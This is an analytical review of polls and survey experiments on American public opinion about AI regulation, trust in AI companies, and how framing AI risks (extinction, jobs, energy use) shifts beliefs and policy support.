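The Annenberg Public Policy Center of the University of Pennsylvania surveyed largely the same adults twice. Its *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 65 percent of 1,330 adults interviewed in February and March said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the figure at 68 percent of 1,320 adults questioned in June and July, 1,241 of whom had also answered the first survey. The rise was 2.5 points before rounding, with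 a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 7.2, so support may not have changed.

Over the same four months, respondents' views on regulation in general hardly changed, but opposition to new data centres in their own area rose from 49 to 61 percent, far more than chance would explain. The panel was therefore large enough to detect a substantial change of opinion.

Support for regulation also extends well beyond people who dislike AI. In the spring survey, 43 percent of those who expected AI's effect on the country to be very positive still said the government had done too little. Annenberg's researchers describe the issue as unusually free of partisanship, but this is true only in comparison with other American political issues. Democrats and Republicans were 65 points apart on whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump, compared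 with 75 points or more on immigration, inflation and the economy.

Most Americans want the government to do more to regulate AI but doubt that it will do it well. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 adults, 67 percent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 percent in 2024. That share fell from 70 to 61 percent among Republicans and rose from 54 to 74 percent among Democrats. The White House changed hands between the two surveys, so the answers probably reflect feelings about the president as much as judgements of AI policy.

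### Trust in AI companies

In both 2024 and 2026, Pew found that 59 percent of respondents had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The parties diverged on this question too, with distrust falling from 60 to 53 percent among Republicans and rising from 59 to 65 percent among Democrats.

Gallup asks more broadly about businesses. In 2026, 27 percent of respondents trusted businesses a lot or some to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent in 2025 but somewhat more than in 2023 and 2024. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30 percent in 2025 to 20 percent in 2026.

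In the 2023 YouGov poll, 82 percent said they did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. These questions differ, since someone can trust an executive in general and still not want that executive writing the rules, so the 8-point gap does not show that trust rose. The safer conclusion is that most Americans distrusted these companies in 2023 and still do.

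People who distrust the AI industry tend to be more supportive of regulating it. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* examined this link using a survey taken between May and July 2023. It combined three questions into a measure of trust in the industry: whether people trusted AI companies, whether they believed developers put safety over profits, and whether they thought developers could control their systems. It then estimated how support for restrictions varied with trust, holding constant age, politics, income and other characteristics.

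People whose trust in the industry was one standard deviation higher were 0.27 standard deviations less supportive of slowing AI down and 0.11 less supportive of banning its most advanced forms. Controlling for how risky people thought AI was reduced the first figure to 0.14, and the link with bans disappeared. Perceived risk was the strongest predictor of support for both policies. People who trust the companies may want fewer restrictions partly because they see less danger.

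The same study is less clear about trust in government. The researchers conclude that people with more trust in government favour regulation, but their model supports this only when it holds trust in companies constant, because people who trust governments tend to trust companies as well. In the raw answers, those who said they trusted governments were less likely to support a slowdown, with a correlation of −0.28.

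### Whom people want in charge

Survey results on who should regulate AI differ, mostly because pollsters offer different choices. Fox News let voters choose among the technology industry (28 percent), state governments (26), Congress (24) and the president (11), and about one in ten wanted no regulation. The industry was the most common single choice, but 35 percent chose part of the federal government, either Congress or the president.

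In early 2026, Annenberg asked who should take the lead, offering only the federal government and the states as choices. Fifty-two percent chose the federal government, 15 percent chose the states, and 33 percent were not sure. These results are weak evidence of public backing for either side in the dispute over preemption, because a third of respondents were unsure and the survey did not ask the rest whether a federal law should stop a state from going further.

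Confidence in governments' ability to regulate AI varies widely between countries. In a 17-country study by the accounting firm KPMG, published in early 2023 and cited by Axios, 71 percent of people thought AI regulation was necessary. Confidence in the government's ability to provide it was 49 percent in the United States, 47 percent in Japan and 45 percent in Britain, but 70 percent in India and 86 percent in China. People in countries where criticising the government is risky may not answer this question freely.

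### Four polls after the September calls

Four national polls came out in the weeks after Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported the Reuters/Ipsos poll, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported the CBS/YouGov poll. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the same title as the university's March poll. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reported a survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. The table compares what each poll found about the pace of development.

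| Poll | Date and sample | What it asked about pace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS/YouGov | 16–18 September; 2,051 adults; margin 2.5 points | Whether development should slow or stop | Americans wanted to slow it but not stop it |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September; 1,277 adults, online; margin 3 points | Whether slowing down would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad, the rest unsure or silent |
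| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September; adults nationwide | What American AI companies should do | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down, 14% keep the current pace, 5% speed up |
| AP-NORC | Published before the November elections; adults nationwide | Whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or about right | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

Quinnipiac's last two figures on pace come from *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, a report by the Egyptian news site El Balad.

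Of these surveys, only the Reuters/Ipsos poll measured how many people had noticed the calls. It found that 69 percent said they had followed the news that major AI companies wanted a slowdown and more oversight, though people tend to overstate how closely they follow the news. In the same poll, 73 percent worried that the companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm.

Quinnipiac found the largest majority for rules. It asked whether companies that develop AI should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86 percent said yes and 9 percent no. In the same poll, 45 percent had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies and another 29 percent had little. Since 86 percent support standards and 74 percent distrust the leaders, at least 60 percent must do both. Most Americans therefore agree with the executives' request for outside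 checks but do not trust the executives, and that distrust may be one reason they agree.

None of these figures shows why people thought the companies had asked for regulation. The closest question on motives comes from a CBS News (2026) poll of 2,064 adults in May, four months before the calls. It found that 78 percent thought AI companies were encouraging the use of AI to give themselves more power, 78 percent to replace human workers, 71 percent to advance science and medicine, and 68 percent to make tasks easier. Respondents answered yes or no to each motive separately, so at least 49 percent must have thought the companies were seeking both power and scientific and medical advances.

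The same 78 percent did not necessarily regard the September calls as a bid for power. Encouraging people to use AI and asking the government to slow it down are different acts, and a person who distrusts the first may welcome the second. Pollsters could find out by asking people whether they think the motive for the calls was sincere fear, protection from competitors or publicity.

### How the question changes the answer

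Three polls in one month found that 55, 64 and 77 percent of Americans wanted slower AI development, if Quinnipiac's "stop" and "slow down" answers are counted together. These differences are not evidence that opinion is volatile. Ipsos reported many people as unsure, while the AP-NORC answers left hardly anyone undecided. Quinnipiac included a reason in its first two answers, that safety could then be evaluated, which makes them more attractive.

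The clearest case is the question of whether AI is good or bad overall. In October, The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reported an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in which 57 percent called AI bad for society and 42 percent called it good. A few weeks earlier, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 39 percent saw a negative impact and 11 percent a positive one. The 18-point difference in negative answers reflects how many people each poll left undecided, not a rise in hostility over a few weeks. The ABC News poll left almost nobody undecided, while the Reuters poll left half its sample undecided. The table shows six polls from 2026, in percent.

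| Poll | Negative | Positive | Equal, unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 39 | 9 | 52 |
| Pew, February | 40 | 16 | 44 |
| Annenberg, June–July | 39 | 18 | 43 |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September | 39 | 11 | 50 |
| Quinnipiac, September | 53 | 34 | 13 |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | 57 | 42 | 1 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because Pew asked about the next 20 years, Annenberg about the next ten and Quinnipiac about daily life. But in these polls about 40 percent of people are negative when they can say that the effects are equal or that they are not sure, and a majority is negative when they are asked to pick a side. A headline saying that most Americans think AI is bad is accurate about the answers to a two-way question, but around four in ten would choose a milder answer if they could. Removing the milder options raises the positive share even more than the negative share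 in these polls, which makes the public look more divided than it is.

Wording also affects how many people seem to fear extinction. Quinnipiac found that 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". When the ABC poll asked how high the risk of human extinction was, 33 percent of Americans said high. Both results can be right, since people can be somewhat concerned about a remote possibility, and an advocate can cite either one. More people in the ABC poll gave a high rating to the risks of hacking (73 percent) and job losses (65 percent). When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52 percent chose people using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents.

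The 86 percent support for "independent safety standards" in the Quinnipiac poll doesn't show which kind of standards voters prefer. The phrase could mean the government veto Amodei had asked for in June, or an auditor of the company's own choosing, as in the White House accord announced the day before Quinnipiac published the poll. Large majorities still favor caution when a question weighs it against competitiveness. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 percent thought safe and responsible development more important than staying ahead of the world, while 23 percent thought the reverse. But Quinnipiac also found that 69 percent considered it important to keep competing with China, as El Balad reported, so many people want both.

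Support can also be widespread but weak. In a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, AI ranked last among 13 issues they said they cared about, according to *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026), on the news site Semafor. The poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, the New York legislator whom an industry-funded super PAC had helped to defeat. A sponsor who wants AI to be a leading issue has no reason to exaggerate how little voters care about it, so this result is more credible than the poll's finding that voters want the public, rather than Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide AI's future. Politicians may therefore lose few votes by ignoring an 86 percent majority on AI.

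Zaller's theory that people build answers on the spot suggests that such opinions are also unstable. Annenberg's panel allows a rough test. The correlation between people's spring and summer answers about AI's effect on the country was 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect match. For how often people used AI, a question about their own behaviour, it was 0.66. Views on AI thus shifted a good deal between interviews, about as much as people's reports of their own habits, but they were far from random.

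### Did the calls move opinion?

The Reuters/Ipsos polls seem to show that they did. The share who saw a negative impact rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September, the highest since Reuters and Ipsos first asked the question in March. But each poll has its own sampling error, and the error of a difference combines the two. If the August poll had about as many respondents as September's 1,277, the 95 percent margin for the change is

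$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.36 \times 0.64}{1277} + \frac{0.39 \times 0.61}{1277}} \approx 0.038,$$

or about 3.8 points. The real change could therefore lie anywhere between a fall of 0.8 points and a rise of 6.8. If opinion had not moved at all, two polls of this size would still differ by 3 points or more about 12 percent of the time. Each poll would have needed roughly 2,000 respondents for a 3-point rise to pass the usual test, and somewhat more once one allows for weighting.

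The polls could also have missed a real effect. Only 69 percent of people had followed the news, so an effect confined to them would look almost a third smaller in the national figure. The calls would have had to turn more than 5 percent of these followers negative before the change exceeded the margin of error.

Quinnipiac's polls moved slightly the other way, from 55 percent expecting more harm than good from AI in March to 53 percent in September. The university called the result little changed. March's margin of error was 3.3 points, so if the September sample was of similar size, the margin for the difference is nearly 5 points. A rise of more than about 3 points in the share expecting harm would be hard to reconcile with these figures, despite alarming news between the polls that included the Hugging Face incident in July and the public resignation of an Anthropic researcher in September.

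Two polls cannot show whether views on the pace of AI were just as steady, because their answer options differed. Pew found in February that 63 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly, and AP-NORC found in the autumn that 64 percent said "too fast." But 16 percent of Pew's respondents were not sure, while AP-NORC's three answers account for practically everyone. If Pew's unsure respondents had divided like the rest, its figure would have been 75 percent, and the polls would show a fall of 11 points.

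The 86 percent support for independent standards can't be compared with an earlier figure, because Quinnipiac's March question about regulation was whether the government was doing enough. These polls therefore contain no evidence that the calls increased support for rules, and there was not much room for an increase. In July 2023, 72 percent of YouGov's respondents already preferred to slow AI development, so the executives who asked for a slowdown in 2026 were moving towards a position that most of the public had held for years. Such calls can still matter by making an issue more prominent or by making it politically safer for officials to act, but a poll about attitudes would not detect either effect.

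### Does exposure to AI news change minds?

National polls cannot connect what a person read with what that person thinks. *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* (Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues, 2025), a Dutch study, tried to do so during ChatGPT's first year. It examined whether the press was driving a moral panic, a burst of intense and mostly negative public concern of the kind sociologists have described after many new technologies. The researchers surveyed the same adults repeatedly between January and October 2023 and collected 2,056 articles about ChatGPT from 11 Dutch newspapers and news sites over those months.

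At the start, respondents reported how many days a week they used each news outlet. For each wave of the survey, the researchers estimated each person's exposure to news about ChatGPT by multiplying that number by the count of articles on it the outlet had published in the previous four weeks, then adding up the results for all outlets. They also used software to score each sentence about ChatGPT as positive, neutral or negative, so that the estimate could reflect the tone of the coverage.

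News exposure made people more likely to hear of ChatGPT. Among those who had not yet heard of it, the estimated chance of learning of it before the next survey wave was 45 percent for people whose news exposure was one standard deviation below average, 49 percent for those with average exposure, and 54 percent for those one standard deviation above. Overall awareness rose from 56 percent in the first months of 2023 to 88 percent in the autumn.

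Exposure to news coverage did not change what people thought of ChatGPT. The researchers asked people who had heard of it whether it would have a large effect on society and whether it would make society better or worse, and controlled for their previous answers. Neither the tone of the coverage nor the strength of its language had a significant effect on either judgement. Average opinion stayed slightly negative throughout. The share of negative sentences in the news fell over the ten months, and the team found no moral panic in the press or the public.

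The result fits Bernard Cohen's remark about what the press can influence, but the study had little chance of finding a strong effect of tone because the tone barely changed from month to month. Dubèl and colleagues estimated exposure from people's usual habits rather than from the articles they had read, which tends to make real effects look smaller. The sample was not random, and only 750 of the 1,212 respondents from early 2023 remained by the autumn. The news Dutch readers saw in 2023 was also very different from the American news of September 2026.

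### Local officials

Officials are much harder to survey than voters, because there are few of them and most are busy. The best evidence concerns American local government. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), by Sophia Hatz, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues, reports a survey conducted in 2022 and again in 2023, before and after ChatGPT caused a surge in attention to AI. The officials expected AI to increase surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, but also to benefit innovation and infrastructure. Many felt they did not know enough to make decisions about it.

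A majority supported government oversight of AI, including policies on data privacy, unemployment caused by AI, and safety and fairness. Democrats were more consistently in favour in both years. The main change was among Republicans, who moved to majority support between the two survey waves. During that time, AI executives were first asking for regulation, but people were also becoming familiar with ChatGPT, and the effects of these two developments cannot be separated with only two waves.

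The shift came before AI regulation became a dispute between the Trump administration and the states, so it may not have lasted. Republican voters, at least, had not turned against regulation by mid-2026, when 58 percent of them told Annenberg that the government had done too little. Local officials also have no say over the training of frontier models. They influence AI mostly through what their own offices buy and whether they grant building permits for data centres. The share of their constituents strongly opposed to a new data centre in their area rose from 31 percent in the spring of 2026 to 44 percent by the summer.

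## Experiments on how AI risk is described

In a framing experiment, researchers randomly assign survey participants to read messages that present the same subject in different ways. A control group reads no text or only a neutral definition, to show how people would have answered without the messages. Random assignment should make the groups alike in age, politics and earlier opinions, apart from small chance differences. The experiment can therefore link people's opinions to what they have read, unlike a poll.

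The effect of a text is the difference between two averages:

$$\text{effect} = \bar{Y}_{\text{text}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{control}}$$

Suppose people rate AI's danger from 1 to 5, and readers of an alarming article average 0.28 points higher than the control group. That gap would appear if 28 of every 100 readers answered one point higher than they otherwise would have and the other 72 answered as before. Because experiments use different scales, it helps to express each effect as a share of the distance between the lowest and highest answers. Here that distance is four points, so the effect is 7 percent. Statistical significance does not measure the size of an effect. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the text had no effect, and in a big sample even a trivial effect can have a tiny p-value.

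### The claim that extinction distracts

Shortly after the extinction statement of May 2023, the editors of the journal Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They also wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, an essay that disputes the editorial. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, said that "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" was hijacking attention from the problem that regulation needed to solve. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, complained that such talk diverted resources and legislators' attention. Within the industry, Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, also worried that speculative predictions would crowd out more immediate challenges.

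The computer scientist Blake Richards and three colleagues suggested in the magazine Noema that public discussion tends to concentrate on a few subjects because people and institutions have limited attention, and people take cues from one another about where to direct it.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical paper, analyzes the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from the harm AI does today. According to this argument, the talk has effects such as more hype and investment and a larger public role for technology executives, and anything with those effects distracts from present harms. The paper argues that the talk may not have caused the effects, because the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. It also questions whether more investment would make anyone neglect present harms. But it accepts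 that executives who resist regulation while advocating self-regulation could well distract from those harms.

Warnings about extinction could distract from other AI risks in two ways. Readers might come to care less about biased software, or editors, legislators and funders might spend their limited time and money on extinction instead. The first effect is much easier to test than the second.

### Three experiments with extinction headlines

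*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested whether readers become distracted. The two political scientists recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The February 2024 experiment had 3,000 Americans, the May experiment had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June experiment had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice.

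Hoes and Gilardi gave one group five headlines, each with its opening text, that presented AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about AI's present harms, and a third read five about its benefits. The control group saw no headlines. They took real news items and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of The New York Times, so that the texts would differ in subject but not in writing quality.

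In the February experiment, participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing existential risks, present harms and benefits. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question mixed likelihood with impact, so in May they asked instead how likely each outcome was within ten years and how great its impact would be if it happened. In June they asked all three questions.

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June on a scale from 1 to 5, or 6 to 7 percent of the scale. The June participants also gave ratings on a scale from 1 to 10, where the rise was 0.31 points, or 3 percent, and was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

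If the distraction claim is true, the same headlines should lower people's ratings of present harms. The table shows the difference in those ratings between readers of the extinction headlines and the control group.

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
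| Capability | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-values need adjusting because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would be expected to pass the 5 percent threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After the adjustment, only one of the seven effects is clearly significant, and it is the opposite of what the distraction claim implies, since people who had read about extinction in February thought AI more capable of causing present harms.

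The fall of 0.42 in May is the best evidence for distraction, and it missed the threshold by a hair. It did not reappear in June, when the sample was larger and each person rated every statement about present harms instead of one picked at random. The June figures are also precise enough to rule out a large fall. A p-value of 0.45, which is the figure for impact in June before adjustment, implies a standard error of about 0.146, so the 95 percent confidence interval is

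$$0.11 \pm 1.96 \times 0.146 \approx (-0.18,\ 0.40).$$

The headlines therefore lowered that rating by at most about 0.2 points, or 2 percent of the scale. The limit for likelihood, calculated the same way, is almost identical.

In every group, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising because human extinction would be worse than harms such as biased hiring software. Perhaps they did not take extinction literally, or perhaps they rated present harms so highly that the scale left little room to rate extinction higher.

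The article's title is somewhat firmer than its results, which Hoes and Gilardi call mixed. Hoes gave a better summary in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. Ratings are also a lenient test of whether one risk distracts from another, since a person can rate every danger highly but has limited time to pay attention to them.

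### Editors, legislators and funders

A survey experiment that shows people five headlines provides little evidence about institutions. A front page has room for only a few stories and a Senate committee has time for a limited number of hearings, so a story about extinction can displace one about facial recognition even if no reader's concern changes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, treats the Zurich result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effects on institutions' agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can obscure well-documented harms.

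The evidence on whether extinction warnings draw attention or money away from AI's present harms is observational, because researchers can't randomly assign such warnings to parliaments. A writer who works in AI governance, and who acknowledged being closer to the extinction camp, looked for these effects after the warnings of 2023. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the dangers of powerful models. In August 2023, after the most intense coverage of extinction, the Ford Foundation gave 1.33 million dollars to the Algorithmic Justice League and 1.1 million to DAIR, the institute behind the critical reply to the pause letter. Online searches for most present harms, and for the people and organisations that campaign against them, held steady or rose. In a simple statistical model, increases in searches about existential risk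 were associated with fewer searches about copyright and more about the Algorithmic Justice League, and mostly had no detectable link with the other searches.

The Bletchley Park summit is evidence to the contrary. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, although the British organisers said existing international and national processes were better suited to addressing present harms.

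This check is weak, as the writer conceded. ChatGPT increased interest in everything to do with AI, which could hide a loss, and foundations often plan grants many months ahead. It is unclear how much DAIR would have received in a year without the extinction statement. Still, the warnings did not deprive this work of money or attention within months. This is consistent with the counts of news articles, in which existential risk was rare.

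### Mock news articles

A longer text can change people's views more than a headline can. In 2021, Bingaman and colleagues found that a single sentence had little effect on support for AI's development. Support was 58 percent among people who read no message, 59 percent among those who read a hopeful sentence, and 55 percent among those who read a frightening one.

In May 2024 American researchers tested whole articles on respondents from an online panel matched to the census. All respondents read a one-sentence definition of AI, and the control group of 1,330 people read nothing more. Another 829 people read a mock news article of about 400 words on how AI would improve health care, work, public safety and education. The remaining 877 read one of similar length on the same subjects, which warned of serious errors, unfeeling robots, surveillance and students who no longer learn to write.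 Most of these risks were present or near-term.

The researchers measured opinions on scales from 1 to 7. The article on risks lowered people's expectations of AI's effects on daily life by 0.80 points, and the article on benefits raised them by 0.40. The article on risks made people 0.67 points less inclined to think that the benefits outweigh the risks, and the article on benefits made them 0.24 points more inclined to. The published effects on support for AI's further development are identical to these last two. That could be a coincidence, but it looks like a copying error, so the figures for support may be wrong.

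Views on regulation changed less. People who read about risks rated federal regulation 0.21 points more important than the control group did, while the article on benefits made no significant difference. The article on risks also affected attitudes toward science in general. Its readers had less faith in science's ability to solve problems and agreed more strongly that scientists should understand a technology's problems before releasing it.

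The design may have exaggerated these effects, because the researchers ended the survey for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article to read, so it kept its impatient members, which may be why it was so much larger. People who stayed to read may have cared more about AI to begin with, so random assignment no longer guarantees that the groups were alike. Both article groups faced the same rule, however, so the 1.2-point gap between their expectations is a fair measure of how much such articles can make readers' expectations differ.

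Articles about catastrophic AI risk also change opinions, though not always about catastrophe. Between January and May 2026, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and other major harms, one of which compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, participants viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. The Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are if opinions changed than if they did not, were about 147,000 for AI's effect on society and 37 for safety testing.

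The evidence for the drop in confidence in testing is weaker than it looks. Participants answered different questions about testing before and after the reading, always in the same order, and this part of the study compared their answers only with their own earlier ones. The later questions may simply have been harder to answer hopefully. The evidence on whether people became more worried about losing control of AI was inconclusive, which is surprising after such a text. In the main part of the study, with 718 other people, it made little or no difference whether a neutral article described AI in human terms, such as "how they think", or in mechanical ones. Hou and colleagues suggest that what a text says matters more than its style.

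*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports identical surveys taken before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard University about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Attendees' median estimate of the chance that unrestrained AI development would lead to an existential catastrophe rose from 50 to 70 percent, and the people who knew least beforehand changed their estimates most. But only 89 people answered both surveys, they had chosen to attend, and many already put the chance at 50 percent before the event. There was also no control group, so the results are weak evidence of how a typical newspaper reader would respond.

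### Energy use

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans about AI's effects on the environment. Some read that AI saves energy in buildings and speeds up the move away from fossil fuels. Others read that AI's energy use rivals that of whole countries. The control group read neither text. The researchers attributed each text to either a scientist or a journalist, and the choice made almost no difference.

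People rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100, and the control group averaged 8.5. The hopeful text raised ratings by 20.5 points, while the critical text lowered them by 29.4, from mildly favourable to clearly unfavourable. The critical text also lowered ratings of AI's effect on humanity in general by 10.5 points, but the hopeful text had no such effect.

Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies, measured on a similar scale, rose by 5.4 points after the critical text. The 4.2-point fall after the hopeful text was not statistically significant, although the paper's summary lists it as a result. The researchers had predicted the direction of each change and used one-sided tests, which count only changes in that direction. With a two-sided test, even the 5.4-point rise would have just missed the 5 percent threshold.

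Support for government subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling moved much more, by 15.4 points after the hopeful text, probably because the text had described that technology. The hopeful text also increased people's interest in AI-enabled thermostats, fridges and washing machines, and the critical text did not reduce it. Brodeur and colleagues infer that optimism attracts buyers and pessimism does not deter them. This fits the appliance results, but readers of the critical text said they would use AI less in future, a drop of 9.3 points.

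Every version of the text, hopeful or critical, made people feel less informed about AI and the environment than the control group felt. The researchers suggest that respondents had not previously connected the idea that AI consumes energy with the idea that it can help save energy.

### Jobs and children against extinction

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction are a poor way to get the public to act. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise people against AI risks, and their co-authors are from the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They regard extinction as a real danger, but they advise campaigners to talk first about harms that people already recognise, and then to turn the resulting pressure into rules, such as safety tests and independent audits, that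 would also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three psychological mechanisms that might weaken warnings about AI. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, and defend themselves against reminders by dismissing them. They underestimate exponential growth, so a story about AI that rapidly improves itself seems unreal. They also remember information better and care about it more when they can connect it with their own lives, which is hard to do with an event that has never happened. These ideas come from research on other subjects, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms affect warnings about AI.

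Their own evidence comes from a test of 18 messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The test used maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four of the messages at random. For each question, they picked the message that would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative, and the one that would make them least likely to. Each message appeared about 3,500 times in the whole survey, or more than three times per person on average, which is plenty for a reliable ranking.

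Messages about jobs ranked first and those about children second. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while those about inequality, mental health and extinction did worse. Extinction ranked last of the six topics overall but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The design supports the ranking but not the stronger conclusion that warnings of extinction are ineffective. When people must choose a best and a worst message, some message will come last even if all of them work well. The researchers had no control group, didn't measure opinions before and after, and didn't offer participants a petition to sign. Participants also had to predict what would make them act, and such predictions are often wrong. The researchers conclude that the theme matters more than the wording, but the mental health theme did badly largely because of one message, about a chatbot therapist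 who made a user doubt what was real. Each theme had only three messages, so one awkward sentence could greatly lower its score.

Trippenbach and colleagues also note that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. They rose only in late August 2025, together with searches about the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. The timing is striking, but a single news story with a named victim can't establish how a theme affects public interest in regulation.

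Later experiments support parts of the argument. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal from Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, set out plans for experiments in Britain and the United States, each with eight groups. The British trial, which Social Change Lab published in March 2026, did assign its 3,467 participants at random. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. The trial is better evidence than the American ranking that extinction is less effective than other harms at moving people to act. However, job losses were only moderately effective in Britain, and environmental harm, which scored highest, was not among the six American themes. The index also doesn't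 show how many more people would act.

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story about harm from AI. All the stories increased concern, but those about identifiable people increased it more than those with statistics, apparently because readers found them more vivid.

Moving a danger closer in time does not have the same effect. In March 2024, Anil Menon and his colleague Zhang told randomly chosen groups of Americans that AI able to replace many workers would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, those given the nearest date were not significantly more alarmed than those given the most distant. Menon called Americans' beliefs about the risks of automation "stubborn". This is a problem for campaigners who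 hope that short deadlines will rouse the public. It does not contradict the research on victims, though, because giving people a date does not tell them a story about a victim.

Describing a real incident can make extinction seem less abstract. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious played scripts about AI risk to separate focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned dials to show their reactions as they listened. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) reports that the July scripts used warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei to argue that catastrophe was worth worrying about, and that conservatives were not convinced. In August the firm replaced the warnings with an account of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed far-fetched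 to them.

The comparison was not controlled, because the August groups were new people and Engagious had also changed other parts of the script, for instance by admitting that the danger sounded like Hollywood. But the result fits the research on vividness, and it may be one reason extinction did poorly in October 2025, when campaigners had no such incident to describe.

### From beliefs to policy, and from policy to action

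Texts change beliefs about AI much more than they change views about what government should do. The table gives the effects of the mock news articles and the environmental texts as percentages of each scale's length.

| Text | Change in beliefs about AI's effects | Change in support for regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Mock article on AI's risks | 13.3% more negative | 3.5% higher |
| Mock article on AI's benefits | 6.7% more positive | No significant change |
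| AI's energy use rivals that of nations | 14.7% more negative | 2.7% higher |
| AI saves energy | 10.3% more positive | 2.1% lower, not significant |

Both critical texts increased support for regulation by only a fifth to a quarter as much as they changed beliefs. Part of the reason is that support was already high. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, the control group, which read nothing, averaged 71 percent of the way up the scale. That still left room for support to rise, so high initial support is probably not the whole explanation.

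People also support rules for reasons unrelated to the message. In the July focus groups, Engagious found that participants favoured all six policies in the script, including government tests of AI systems and a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. Conservatives liked the specific measures better than the idea of "more regulation". If this is typical, campaigners can win support for testing AI without convincing anyone that it might end the world. It would also explain why frightening people about AI adds so little support for rules.

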